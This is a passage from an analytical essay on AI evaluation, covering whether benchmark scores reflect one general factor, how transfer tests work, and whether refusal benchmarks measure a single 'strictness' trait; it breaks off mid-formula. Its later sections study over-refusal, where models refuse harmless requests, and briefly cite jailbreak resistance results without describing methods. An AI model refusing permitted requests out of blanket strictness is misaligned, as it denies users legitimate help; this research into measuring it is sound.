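But size is not the main cause, because the two results still differ when it is held constant. For the 3,502 leaderboard models whose size was available, the correlation after adjusting for size was still positive, at 0.32. In the subset it was −0.625, almost the same as before the adjustment. Size explains some of the positive correlation on the full leaderboard but very little of the negative one.

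The rest of the difference probably comes from how the 188 models were selected. These are the models with published scores for each subtest, and well-known models are over-represented among them. Sha and Zhao suggest that these models may differ in training style as well as size. For example, some developers may have trained heavily for mathematics at the expense of other reasoning, though nobody has shown this. The negative correlation was strongest (−0.68) among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and weaker (−0.30) among the 50 larger ones.

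Which correlation is relevant depends on the models being compared. Among models of similar size in this subset, a good result on one test often comes with a bad result on the other, so anyone choosing between them should look at both scores. Someone replacing a very small model with a very large one can expect both scores to improve.

Effective dimensionality also varies with the models' overall ability. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by average score and computed effective dimensionality for groups of 500 models at a time. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, and rose again to 2.52 near the top. Analyzing the whole leaderboard at once would hide this pattern. They think the strongest models are more varied because their developers emphasize different things, such as reasoning, knowledge or following instructions.

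Including people in the data can change the result even more. Most people find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and score close to random guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single ability score cannot rank people and models correctly on both tests. This is a reason for the four-ability extension of Epoch's index to separate puzzles from scientific knowledge, and data from models alone might not provide it.

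### Which tests go in, and which scores are missing

A factor can appear only if the suite contains tests that measure it. Burnell and colleagues' language modeling factor depends mainly on three tests of text prediction and one of grammar. None of the ten benchmarks Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed measures text prediction directly, so their single factor is not evidence that this ability has merged with the others.

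Haznitrama and colleagues also have some evidence that an unusual test can fall outside the general factor. Across ten models, scores on their visual pattern puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but with a sample that small, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The same puzzles had a correlation of 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another abstract puzzle test, though only six models had taken both. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that a set of similar benchmarks covers every capability.

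Krakauer looked for narrower abilities by subtracting the first component from the five-benchmark data and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as specialization hidden beneath the general factor. However, the subtraction makes negative correlations almost unavoidable. When five tests load about equally on the first component, as these do, the remaining correlations have to average about −0.25.

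The scores with only the time trend removed are more informative. The correlation was 0.90 between GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems) and 0.86 between MATH and GPQA, but only 0.47 between GSM8K and GPQA. Krakauer describes the first pair as execution and the second as reasoning. The first pair is also easier, and differences in difficulty can produce separate factors.

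All the analyses in the table use scores averaged over whole benchmarks or subtests. Averaging removes noise, which tends to make a general factor look stronger. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the first component's share falls from 76% for the six benchmark scores to 41% for 43 subtest scores. The 41% figure comes from the selected 188 models, so the drop is not due to averaging alone.

Averaging can also make a minor pattern look important. In a function-calling benchmark, Sha and Zhao found that the second component accounted for 26% of the variation between categories but only 5% of the variation between individual items. Categories with few items count as much as categories with many, so a few unusual questions can have a large effect.

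Missing scores are another source of disagreement. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. This is reasonable if similar models get similar scores, but it assumes some of the regularity that the analysis is meant to measure. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, this method could also strengthen the pattern that separates Claude models from the rest.

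The four-ability analysis has an even emptier matrix, with scores in only 6% of the cells. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs found two different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that a new model is usually better than its predecessor. One of the four, the older question-answering ability, may partly reflect when developers stopped using certain tests, because the tests that define it most clearly had no results for models released after mid-2024. The four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than a single ability did, but the human results may account for much of that advantage.

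### What a dominant factor does and does not establish

These studies give good evidence that one number for each model can predict much of a typical table of capability scores. Epoch AI found that a model's index score usually comes close to reproducing its results on the separate benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity* also describes a 2024 study by Ruan and colleagues, in which the first component accounted for about 80% of the variation in 77 models' scores. The researchers predicted how stronger models would do on harder tasks using three components from weaker models.

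Such predictions should work best for tests and models like those already in the data. Maimon and colleagues fit their eight factors to 48 older models and then used them to reconstruct the scores of newer ones. The average squared error was 0.10 for the older models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. Maimon and colleagues conclude that the newer models have improved within the existing set of skills. But the error was at least three times as large for the newer models, which one would also expect if some of the skills had changed.

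The studies do not show that a single ability produces the scores. Krakauer points out that psychologists have long distinguished between a general factor, which is a statistical pattern, and general intelligence, which is a cause of good performance. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern can arise without a single cause if different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small skills.

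For example, suppose there are 100 small skills that vary independently between models, and each test score is the sum of a random 60 of them. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, so their scores will correlate at about $36/60 = 0.6$. For ten such tests, the first component would account for about 64% of the variation, close to the 66% that Ilić and Gignac report for their general factor. Yet no general ability exists in this example, and improving one skill would leave the other 99 unchanged.

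## Testing whether two tasks share a skill by changing the model

Thomson's overlapping skills are only one way to get a general factor without a general ability. Quite different mechanisms can produce the same table of scores, but they predict different results when a developer improves a model at one task. Evaluators can therefore retrain a model, or disable part of it, to learn things they would not learn from more scores.

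### Rival explanations of a general factor

AI history has examples of both the "deep" and the "contingent" world that Epoch AI describes. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. That fits the contingent world, where developers have to build each ability separately. Early large language models fit the deep world better, because learning to predict ordinary web text made them good at many language tasks that specialized programs had previously done best.

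Thomson's theory allows for something in between. Psychologists call his small skills "bonds". Suppose repairing software takes 80 bonds and a programming quiz takes 20 of them. Training a model to repair software would improve every bond the quiz needs, but training it on the quiz would improve only a quarter of the bonds needed for repair. If the bonds vary independently and equally between models, the two scores correlate at $20/\sqrt{80 \times 20} = 0.5$. A correlation is the same in both directions, so we can't tell from it that one kind of training is much more useful than the other.

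The psychologists Jensen and Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, although they should draw on few bonds. They also pointed out that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, are unsure whether the evidence for these objections is robust.

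Another possibility is that abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed this theory, called mutualism, in 2006. They compare the mind to a lake, where water quality, plants and fish may all do well together because each supports the others, without a single "lake quality" behind them. In their model, each ability has its own growth limit $K$, and the other abilities can push it higher. With two abilities and a mutual benefit of $c$, growth stops when

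$$x_1 = K_1 + c\,x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + c\,x_1.$$

If the two limits are uncorrelated across people and have the same variance, the final abilities have a correlation of $2c/(1+c^2)$, which is 0.55 when $c$ is 0.3. With the same $c$, raising the first limit by 10 points raises the first ability by 11 points and the second by 3.3.

The evidence for mutualism in people is disputed. If abilities strengthen each other during childhood, the general factor should presumably grow stronger too. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this with data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. It found only a weak rise up to about age ten, and differences in the number of subtests may explain much or all of that rise. Supporters of mutualism have rejected the reasoning behind this criticism.

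In their 2017 review, van der Maas and colleagues note that a mutualism model in which all abilities benefit each other equally implies exactly the same correlations as a model with a single general factor and equal loadings. More scores of the same kind would not help AI evaluators choose between the two models.

Training a model on one task might show whether that task shares a skill with another. If the link between their scores is strictly contingent, training on one leaves the score on an unrelated-looking task unchanged, whereas if the link is strictly deep, anything that improves one score improves the other. The bonds and mutualism models both predict partial gains, so they are harder to tell apart from each other than from the two extremes.

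### How a transfer test works

A transfer test trains a model on one task type and measures the change on another. To find out whether types A and B share a skill, a researcher removes everything resembling B from the training data, trains a copy of the model on A, and tests it on B. Almost any extra training can change how a model answers, so a second copy spends the same amount of compute on unrelated material as a control. A third copy trains on B itself, which shows how much improvement was possible. The result can be expressed as a share of that improvement:

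$$\text{transfer from A to B} = \frac{\text{B score after training on A} - \text{B score of control}}{\text{B score after training on B} - \text{B score of control}}.$$

The researcher then repeats the test in the other direction.

In the invented suite of twenty tasks, suppose the control copy solves 44% of the bank problems, a copy trained on bakery problems solves 70%, and a copy trained on bank problems solves 72%. Training on bakery problems gives a gain of 26 percentage points over the control, compared with 28 for training on bank problems. The transfer is therefore 26/28, or 93%, which is a good reason to count bakery and bank problems as one type. The copy trained on bakery problems should do no better than the control at reading old handwriting.

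The same calculation for the earlier experiment on logic and mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Base gives 92% transfer from logic to mathematics but only 12% from mathematics to logic. These figures measure gains over the untrained model rather than over a control, so some of the 92% may be due to extra training of any kind.

Researchers can also hold out several related tasks at once. In 2021, Google researchers did this with FLAN, a model trained to follow written instructions. They sorted language datasets into clusters, such as translation and sentiment analysis, and tested each version of the model on a cluster after training it only on other clusters. This is stricter than holding out a single dataset, because the model cannot train on a near-duplicate of the test. But the researchers sorted the datasets by content, so two clusters could still require the same skill, and a model could learn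 it from one and use it in the other.

### Training on one domain at a time

Most recent transfer tests use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained open Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. The six domains were mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's inputs or outputs without running it) and questions about tables.

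Mathematics, programming and science scores improved even when the training problems came from other domains. Logic, simulation and table scores improved much less unless the model was trained on that domain. Cheng and colleagues suspect, as do the researchers who ran the Qwen3-4B-Base experiment, that scores in the first three domains improved because the models' original training already included a lot of that material. Training in other domains clearly raised scores on easier mathematics and programming tests, but raised them considerably less on the harder AIME 2024 contest and LiveCodeBench.

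Cheng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all six domains and compared it with models that other teams had trained from the same starting point.

| Test | All six domains | Open-Reasoner-Zero (mathematics) | SimpleRL (mathematics) | General Reasoner (science and mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.3% | 80.8% | 87.0% | 70.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82.6% | 67.4% | 58.1% | 61.1% |
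| HiTab (tables) | 74.2% | 54.1% | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Zebra Puzzle (logic) | 39.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

I would be careful about treating the Zebra Puzzle scores as strong evidence that mathematics training does not teach this kind of logic. The test gives partial credit, so even random guesses in the right format should usually score above zero. The other three models' near-zero scores suggest that they often failed to give a usable answer, so the table may understate their logical ability. The teams also used different amounts of data, which makes this a weaker comparison than the experiment with 3,000 problems per domain.

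The choice of training problems within a domain can matter as much as the domain. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with mostly harder ones, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on HumanEval fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. A test of whether mathematics training helps programming could therefore give noticeably different results depending on which problems are used.

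Two studies from 2026 conflict even more directly over how much training on mathematics helps with other tasks. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained on 1,000 problems from each of six similar domains. Mathematics was among the least useful domains for improving the others. Training on it raised simulation accuracy by only 5.0 percentage points, while training on tables raised it by 14.6. But in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), mathematics was the most useful training domain. That paper measured guaranteed minimum accuracy, and training on mathematics raised this minimum by 25.9 points on general reasoning. Training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered the minimum for mathematics by 4.0 points.

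The studies used different problems, models and measures, so both findings about mathematics could be right. Together with the results of Cheng and colleagues, they are evidence that abilities are neither all separate, since training on tables improved simulation by 14.6 points, nor all governed by a single ability, since SQL training hurt mathematics.

Yang, Liu and colleagues also developed a way to estimate transfer without a separate training run for every domain. Each training step follows a gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that most quickly alters its loss, or measured error. A small step of size $\eta$ against domain A's gradient changes the loss on domain B by approximately

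$$-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B.$$

If the gradients for tasks A and B point in similar directions, training on A should help with B. Choosing training data partly by this alignment gave average accuracy up to 2.8 points higher than choosing it only by how much the model was learning from each domain.

The product $g_A \cdot g_B$ is the same in both directions, so a small training step on either task should reduce the other task's loss by the same amount if the steps are equal in size. One-way gains must therefore come from something else, such as unequal steps, changes over a longer training run, or differences in how loss affects accuracy. An evaluator who relies only on gradient alignment could miss the asymmetry that often appears in full transfer tests.

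### Gains without a shared skill

A score can improve after training on another task even if the two tasks share no skill. Cheng and colleagues describe earlier work in which models improved at mathematics when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong. The effect was often large in Qwen models and much weaker in other families. These rewards contain no information about how to solve the problems, so the training must have changed how the models used abilities they already had. A copy of the model trained with random rewards would therefore be a useful control, especially in experiments with Qwen models.

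*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found something similar with ordinary chat prompts. Reinforcement learning on these prompts, with another model rating the answers, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. But rewarding only answers that a program could check improved open-ended writing and conversation much less, even when the prompts were open-ended. Both kinds of training probably brought out mathematical ability that was already present, so the first result is not good evidence that chatting and contest mathematics are one task type.

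Training can also teach a model to present its answers in a form the grader accepts. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Its models were trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested on four standard benchmarks, including GSM8K and AIME. The training data contained no examples from those benchmarks and no practice with their answer formats, yet scores improved on all four. The gains appeared during reinforcement learning, not during the earlier stage in which the models imitated example answers. Format practice is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the models could still have learned a general habit, such as writing out more steps.

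The training method also affects the result. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning consistently transferred better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy worked solutions. The fine-tuned models often got worse at tasks that did not involve reasoning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning did less damage, but its gains outside mathematics were limited. So if supervised training on one task lowers the score on another, that does not necessarily mean the skills conflict, because the model may have forgotten some of what it knew.

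### Using the base model as a control

Transfer tests are expensive, but public leaderboards already include thousands of fine-tuned models. Many of these were fine-tuned from the same base model. Comparing only models with the same base removes differences in size and original training, which can create a general factor on their own.

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) identifies the base model for 3,360 of the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and treats fine-tuning as an unplanned experiment. Among models built from two Llama and two Qwen base models, it finds three abilities, roughly general reasoning, instruction-following and advanced mathematics. According to the paper, improving general reasoning also improves instruction-following, which in turn improves mathematics.

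This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Benchmark scores must be weighted sums of the abilities, with the same weights for every base model. The separate sources of variation among the fine-tuned models must be nearly independent, and each must directly affect only one ability. Abilities also cannot influence each other in a loop, so the method excludes mutualism by assumption.

Jin and colleagues left out Qwen2-7B, a base model they had considered, because the assumption of independence held best without it. When they added two smaller base models, the first ability changed into a trade-off between reasoning and instruction-following. The link from general reasoning to instruction-following therefore seems to depend on which base models are included.

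They tested the link from instruction-following to mathematics with an actual experiment, fine-tuning four base models on IFEval, the test of following instructions.

| Base model | IFEval, before and after | Hard MATH problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

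Jin and colleagues think these results support the link, but only the Qwen models improved at mathematics. The IFEval gains are hard to interpret because the models trained on that test. Still, training on roughly 500 instruction-following examples raised one model's mathematics score by five points, so a gain of that size on MATH after training on some other task would be weak evidence of better mathematical reasoning.

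### Looking for shared components

Researchers can also test whether two tasks rely on the same parts of a model. To find the parts that matter for one task, they often compare two almost identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A method called attribution patching estimates how much the model's answer to one problem would change if a given neuron behaved as it does on the other. The neurons with the largest effects matter most for the task. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of important parts they share by the number that matter for at least one of them.

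Overlap alone does not prove that two tasks share a skill, and neuropsychologists use a stricter standard. If a patient with brain damage can still read but can no longer do arithmetic, the two abilities may depend on different parts of the brain, or arithmetic may just be more easily disrupted by any damage. A second patient who can do arithmetic but not read makes the latter explanation much less likely. Neuropsychologists call this pair of findings a double dissociation.

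In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 short tasks in four domains and identified the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. On average, these neurons overlapped by 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. They then replaced the activity of one task's important neurons with activity from the alternative problems and tested the model on the other tasks.

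| Source of the altered neurons | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Altering the language neurons caused grammatical errors but left reasoning mostly intact, while altering the physical reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This is a fairly convincing double dissociation, and the overall pattern held in all six models.

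Han and colleagues found that arithmetic, logic and code, which make up the formal reasoning domain, had much more in common with each other than with physical or social reasoning. But Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics or code did little to improve performance on logic puzzles. The two results may be compatible, because Han and colleagues used short logic problems such as syllogisms, while Cheng and colleagues used long puzzles with many constraints. Two tasks could also share neurons even if training a model on one is not enough for it to learn the other.

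Whether two tasks appear to share a skill depends heavily on which parts of the model researchers compare. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined six tasks in five smaller models. They looked at individual neurons and at much larger components (attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which each contain thousands of neurons). They calculated how much more performance on a task dropped when the model lost the parts important to that task than when it lost the parts important to another. The difference was 27 to 29 percentage points for neurons. For the larger components, it was only 0.7 points with one method of finding the important ones and 5.4 with another.

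An evaluator studying neurons would probably conclude that the tasks are distinct, while one studying larger components might conclude that they are all the same. Li and Subramani found 17 components that mattered for all six tasks in one Llama model, but 14 of them were MLP blocks. These blocks probably do general work that any task needs, so sharing them is poor evidence of a shared skill.

The neuron results have a different weakness: there may be no single set of neurons that represents a task. The neurons that mattered in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the important neurons in a typical example. The results also depended heavily on the method used to find important parts. For the larger components, the two methods' results for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while one method's results for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

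A better check is whether the shared parts can perform both tasks. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compared the parts that models use to parse arithmetic expressions with those they use to parse sentences. The two sets sometimes looked similar in a cluster analysis, but neither set could perform the other's task.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem even with two language tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. For each task, the researchers identified attention heads whose removal made a model's answers resemble those of a person with a language impairment such as aphasia. The two sets usually shared more heads than expected by chance, but removing only the shared heads never produced the impairment on either task. Removing a full set produced it on both tasks for only one of the 18 sets.

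### What the model had already learned

A researcher can hold a task out of a new round of training, but the model may have practiced it during its original training, which makes some transfer results hard to interpret. If the original training included many logic puzzles, training on mathematics might revive that ability and look like transfer from mathematics to logic. Cheng and colleagues also explain the gains in mathematics, programming and science by what the original training contained, but they did not test this hypothesis by changing that training.

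The difficulty is greater with commercial models, whose developers rarely disclose their training data. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that could not have leaked into the training data, and checking whether models with high general capability do well on it. But outsiders cannot be sure what is unusual for a model without knowing what it was trained on. Epoch AI also suspects that tests get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make a collection of unusual tests look less related to general capability than they really are.

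Developers know what they trained on, and their spending is a small clue to how much they expect training on one task to improve performance on others. Epoch AI notes that they are investing heavily in specialized training data for particular industries, which would make sense if training on one kind of work did little for the others. But even if skills transferred very well, a developer might pay for such data to gain a small advantage over competitors.

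## Whether tests of refusing harmful requests measure one thing or several

Developers often support claims of broad safety with tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model could pass all of these tests with a single habit of refusing anything that looks dangerous, even though the tests cover many hazards. HarmBench, for example, has requests about cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, harassment and four other subjects, and a multilingual test called MultiJail has 18 categories of harm.

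Suppose every request has an apparent danger from 0 to 10, and each model refuses any request above its own cutoff. Two tests of harmful requests cover different subjects, but both contain requests spread evenly from 4 to 10. An over-refusal test, which checks whether models answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, has requests spread evenly from 2 to 8.

| Model's cutoff | Harmful requests refused (both tests) | Harmless requests answered |
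|---|---|---|
| 4 (strict) | 100% | 33% |
| 6 | 67% | 67% |
| 8 (permissive) | 33% | 100% |

The two tests of refusing harmful requests rank the models identically, and the over-refusal test ranks them in the opposite order. All the scores depend on the cutoff for refusing. A model with better judgment would break this pattern, because it could refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones even when they sound alike.

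An overly cautious model can score well even on tests that require some judgment. In R-Judge, models decide whether an AI agent behaved safely. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690 on this test, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

### Refusal and general capability

Safety tests may instead mostly measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked this for a wide range of safety benchmarks. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

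They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and on the safety benchmarks. They then ran a principal component analysis on the capability benchmark scores alone and used the first component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation, to give each model an overall capability score. For each safety benchmark, they computed the rank correlation between the models' overall capability scores and their scores on that benchmark.

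MT-Bench, a conversation test used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2%. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability.

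For refusal, by contrast, the correlations with capability were negative. The researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench and attacked the models with three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Resistance to these attacks correlated with capability at −31.4%, −42.8% and −28.4%. With 26 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 39% in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so only the second result is good evidence that more capable models were easier to jailbreak. But none of the three fits the idea that refusal tests simply measure capability.

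*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a larger study of 56 benchmarks, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. Across its 53 models, tests of ethics, bias and privacy correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. Tests of refusal and over-refusal were exceptions, but the refusal tests correlated weakly with one another, and many pairs had correlations near or below zero.

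Refusal tests meant to measure the same tendency may disagree partly because they are scored differently. The multiple-choice version of SGBench, a refusal benchmark, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests did than like other refusal tests did. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did. When the researchers classified formats only by whether an AI judge scored the test, sharing a subject no longer predicted similar rankings.

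The study also checked whether one hidden trait could predict item results on two benchmarks as well as two separate traits could. Separate traits raised AUROC by an average of 0.021 for pairs of refusal tests. The gain was 0.062 for a refusal test paired with an over-refusal test, the largest for any pairing of subjects.

A single trait with opposite effects on the two tests could have produced this result, even though it looks like evidence for two traits. In the statistical model, more of a trait always improves both scores, so the model could not represent a cutoff that raises one score and lowers the other. The researchers reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behavior to avoid this problem, but do not mention doing so for over-refusal.

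### Refusal strictness

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used a method that can handle opposite effects. The researchers collected responses from 192 models to 5,255 items in eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. Item response theory (IRT) uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as ADeLe, but estimates each item's difficulty from the models' responses instead of from ratings of its content. It also estimates each item's discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates models just above that difficulty from models just below it. "Ability" is a technical term here and may only mean a tendency to refuse. On OR-Bench-Hard, an over-refusal test, it means a tendency to answer harmless requests.

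They then ran a factor analysis of the eight abilities, using the 134 models with a valid score for every item. One factor accounted for 47% of the variation, two for 69% and three for 77%. They chose three and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

| Benchmark | What it tests | How it is scored | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
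| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
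| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health questions | Text matching | Contextual harm |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are between −0.67 and −0.77. This is roughly what the example with cutoffs predicts. Models that refuse more of HarmBench's requests also tend to refuse more of SORRY-Bench's and more harmless requests. Over-refusal is therefore better described as one end of the strictness scale than as a separate kind of safety.

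Correlations of that size leave about 40% to 55% of the variation in OR-Bench-Hard scores unexplained. Some of that is noise, but some could be real differences in how well models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. That judgment is presumably what most people want from a safe model, and a test containing only harmful requests can't separate it from strictness.

Other work supports the idea that strictness is a lasting trait of a model. *PowerBench* (2026) notes that two earlier over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, also found that models that refuse harmful requests more often tend to refuse safe ones more often. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behavior is stable within model families, across sizes and generations, but can differ greatly between models of similar size from different families. It attributes this to post-training, the later stage in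 which developers shape a model's behavior. If that is right, the 134 models provide less evidence than 134 unrelated models would, because many belong to the same families. Alibaba's Qwen models alone make up 36 of the original 192.

Averaging tests that reward refusal with tests that penalize it gives a total that is hard to interpret. A model that refuses more often can score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but lower on OR-Bench-Hard, and the three tests have an average pairwise correlation of −0.18. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raises this average to 0.78. It also let them reproduce the ranking on the combined score from 25 items with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. But the combined score then measures strictness, so a model that refused every request would rank first.

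### How firm the three factors are

The number of factors, three, is much less certain than the existence of the strictness factor. One measure of fit reached its usual threshold only with three factors, and another did not reach its threshold with any number. One version of parallel analysis gave three factors and another gave two. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed all the items directly, a second dimension greatly improved predictions for models left out of the analysis, a third improved them about half as much, and a fourth added little. Two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalizes complexity. They conclude that there are at least two dimensions and that their data cannot settle whether there is a third.

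The factor names are also uncertain. Do-Not-Answer tests refusal of harmful requests but falls under the truthfulness factor. AdvBench and a test about health together define the contextual harm factor, even though AdvBench mostly contains blunt harmful requests.

Differences in scoring method could also explain the factors. All four benchmarks on the strictness factor use a language model as judge, only the two contextual harm benchmarks use text matching, and the two truthfulness benchmarks use other automatic scorers. With only eight benchmarks, this exact match between factors and scoring methods could be a coincidence, but the 56-benchmark study found that score format strongly affects model rankings. Scoring the same responses in several ways would show whether the contextual harm factor reflects a tendency of the models or is a product of text matching.

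The strictness factor is harder to dismiss as a product of scoring. A shared judge could make scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agree, but it would not ordinarily make both disagree with scores on OR-Bench-Hard. Contextual harm has a correlation of 0.65 with strictness, so the two factors are far from independent even if both are real.

### Dividing HarmBench by form and by subject

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assumed that each model has a single ability on HarmBench. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They first took four datasets about harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Three were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. Only HarmBench, at 67%, varied enough to analyze.

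Their score matrix has 81 models and 398 items, and a model passed an item only if two AI judges both gave its response a perfect score. They hid 20% of the results and asked how well different statistical models could predict them. Their main measure was log-loss,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the statistical model had given to what actually happened. Lower is better. Always predicting a 67% chance of passing would give about 0.63.

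| Statistical model | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One ability, basic version | 0.470 |
| One ability, all items equally discriminating | 0.330 |
| One ability, with a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 |
| Two to ten unnamed abilities | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three abilities, by form of request | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, by subject | 0.255 |

The three forms of request are standard (a direct harmful request), contextual (a request with a longer scenario) and copyright (a request to reproduce protected text). The seven subjects are HarmBench's own harm categories.

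The figure of 0.470 makes the case against a single ability look stronger than it is. The version with equally discriminating items is a special case of the basic version, so the basic version should fit the training data at least as well. The published fit statistics imply that the basic version fit far worse, which suggests that the fitting procedure failed to find a good solution. The better comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, equivalent to an increase in the typical probability given to the correct outcome from about 72% to 77%. This improvement appeared in all five random splits of the data, so Stewart and colleagues have good evidence that one ability is not enough for the whole benchmark.

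The results do not settle how to divide the test. Dividing its items into three forms or seven subjects gives almost equally accurate predictions, and the small difference is within the variation across splits of the data. One reason may be that both schemes put the same 100 copyright items in their own group, which is also the most distinct. The copyright ability has a correlation of only 0.451 with the standard ability and 0.603 with the contextual one, while those two have a correlation of 0.785 with each other.

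This is probably because a model can pass a copyright item without refusing. For example, it can't reproduce a song's lyrics if it never memorized them. Copyright items therefore partly measure what the model has memorized, while the other items depend more on whether it refuses.

Without the copyright items, most of the advantage of assuming separate abilities disappears. Assuming one ability gives a log-loss of 0.293, and assuming separate abilities for standard and contextual requests gives 0.278. The typical probability given to the correct outcome rises only from about 75% to 76%. Even this gain may be an overestimate, because the comparison uses the basic one-ability version, which fit the full benchmark badly. The remaining gap is weak evidence for two distinct kinds of refusal.

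Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If HarmBench measured a single trait, two models with the same overall refusal ability should be equally likely to pass any given item, whichever company built them. Thirteen items failed this check, but only one failed when the researchers matched models separately on their standard, contextual and copyright abilities. This fits the idea that the total score combines several tendencies. However, the researchers estimated the separate abilities from the same items, so the closer matching may also have concealed real differences between the two companies' models.

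### The case for a single dimension

Zhang, Patel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (May 2026). They describe safety as primarily unidimensional, meaning that a model that refuses one type of harmful request generally refuses the others. Their main data are 1.9 million responses to MultiJail's 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages.

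One of their two main statistics does not support this conclusion. The Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin (KMO) statistic was 0.942, a value that psychologists call "marvelous". It is

$$\text{KMO} = \frac{\sum r^2}{\sum r^2 + \sum p^2},$$

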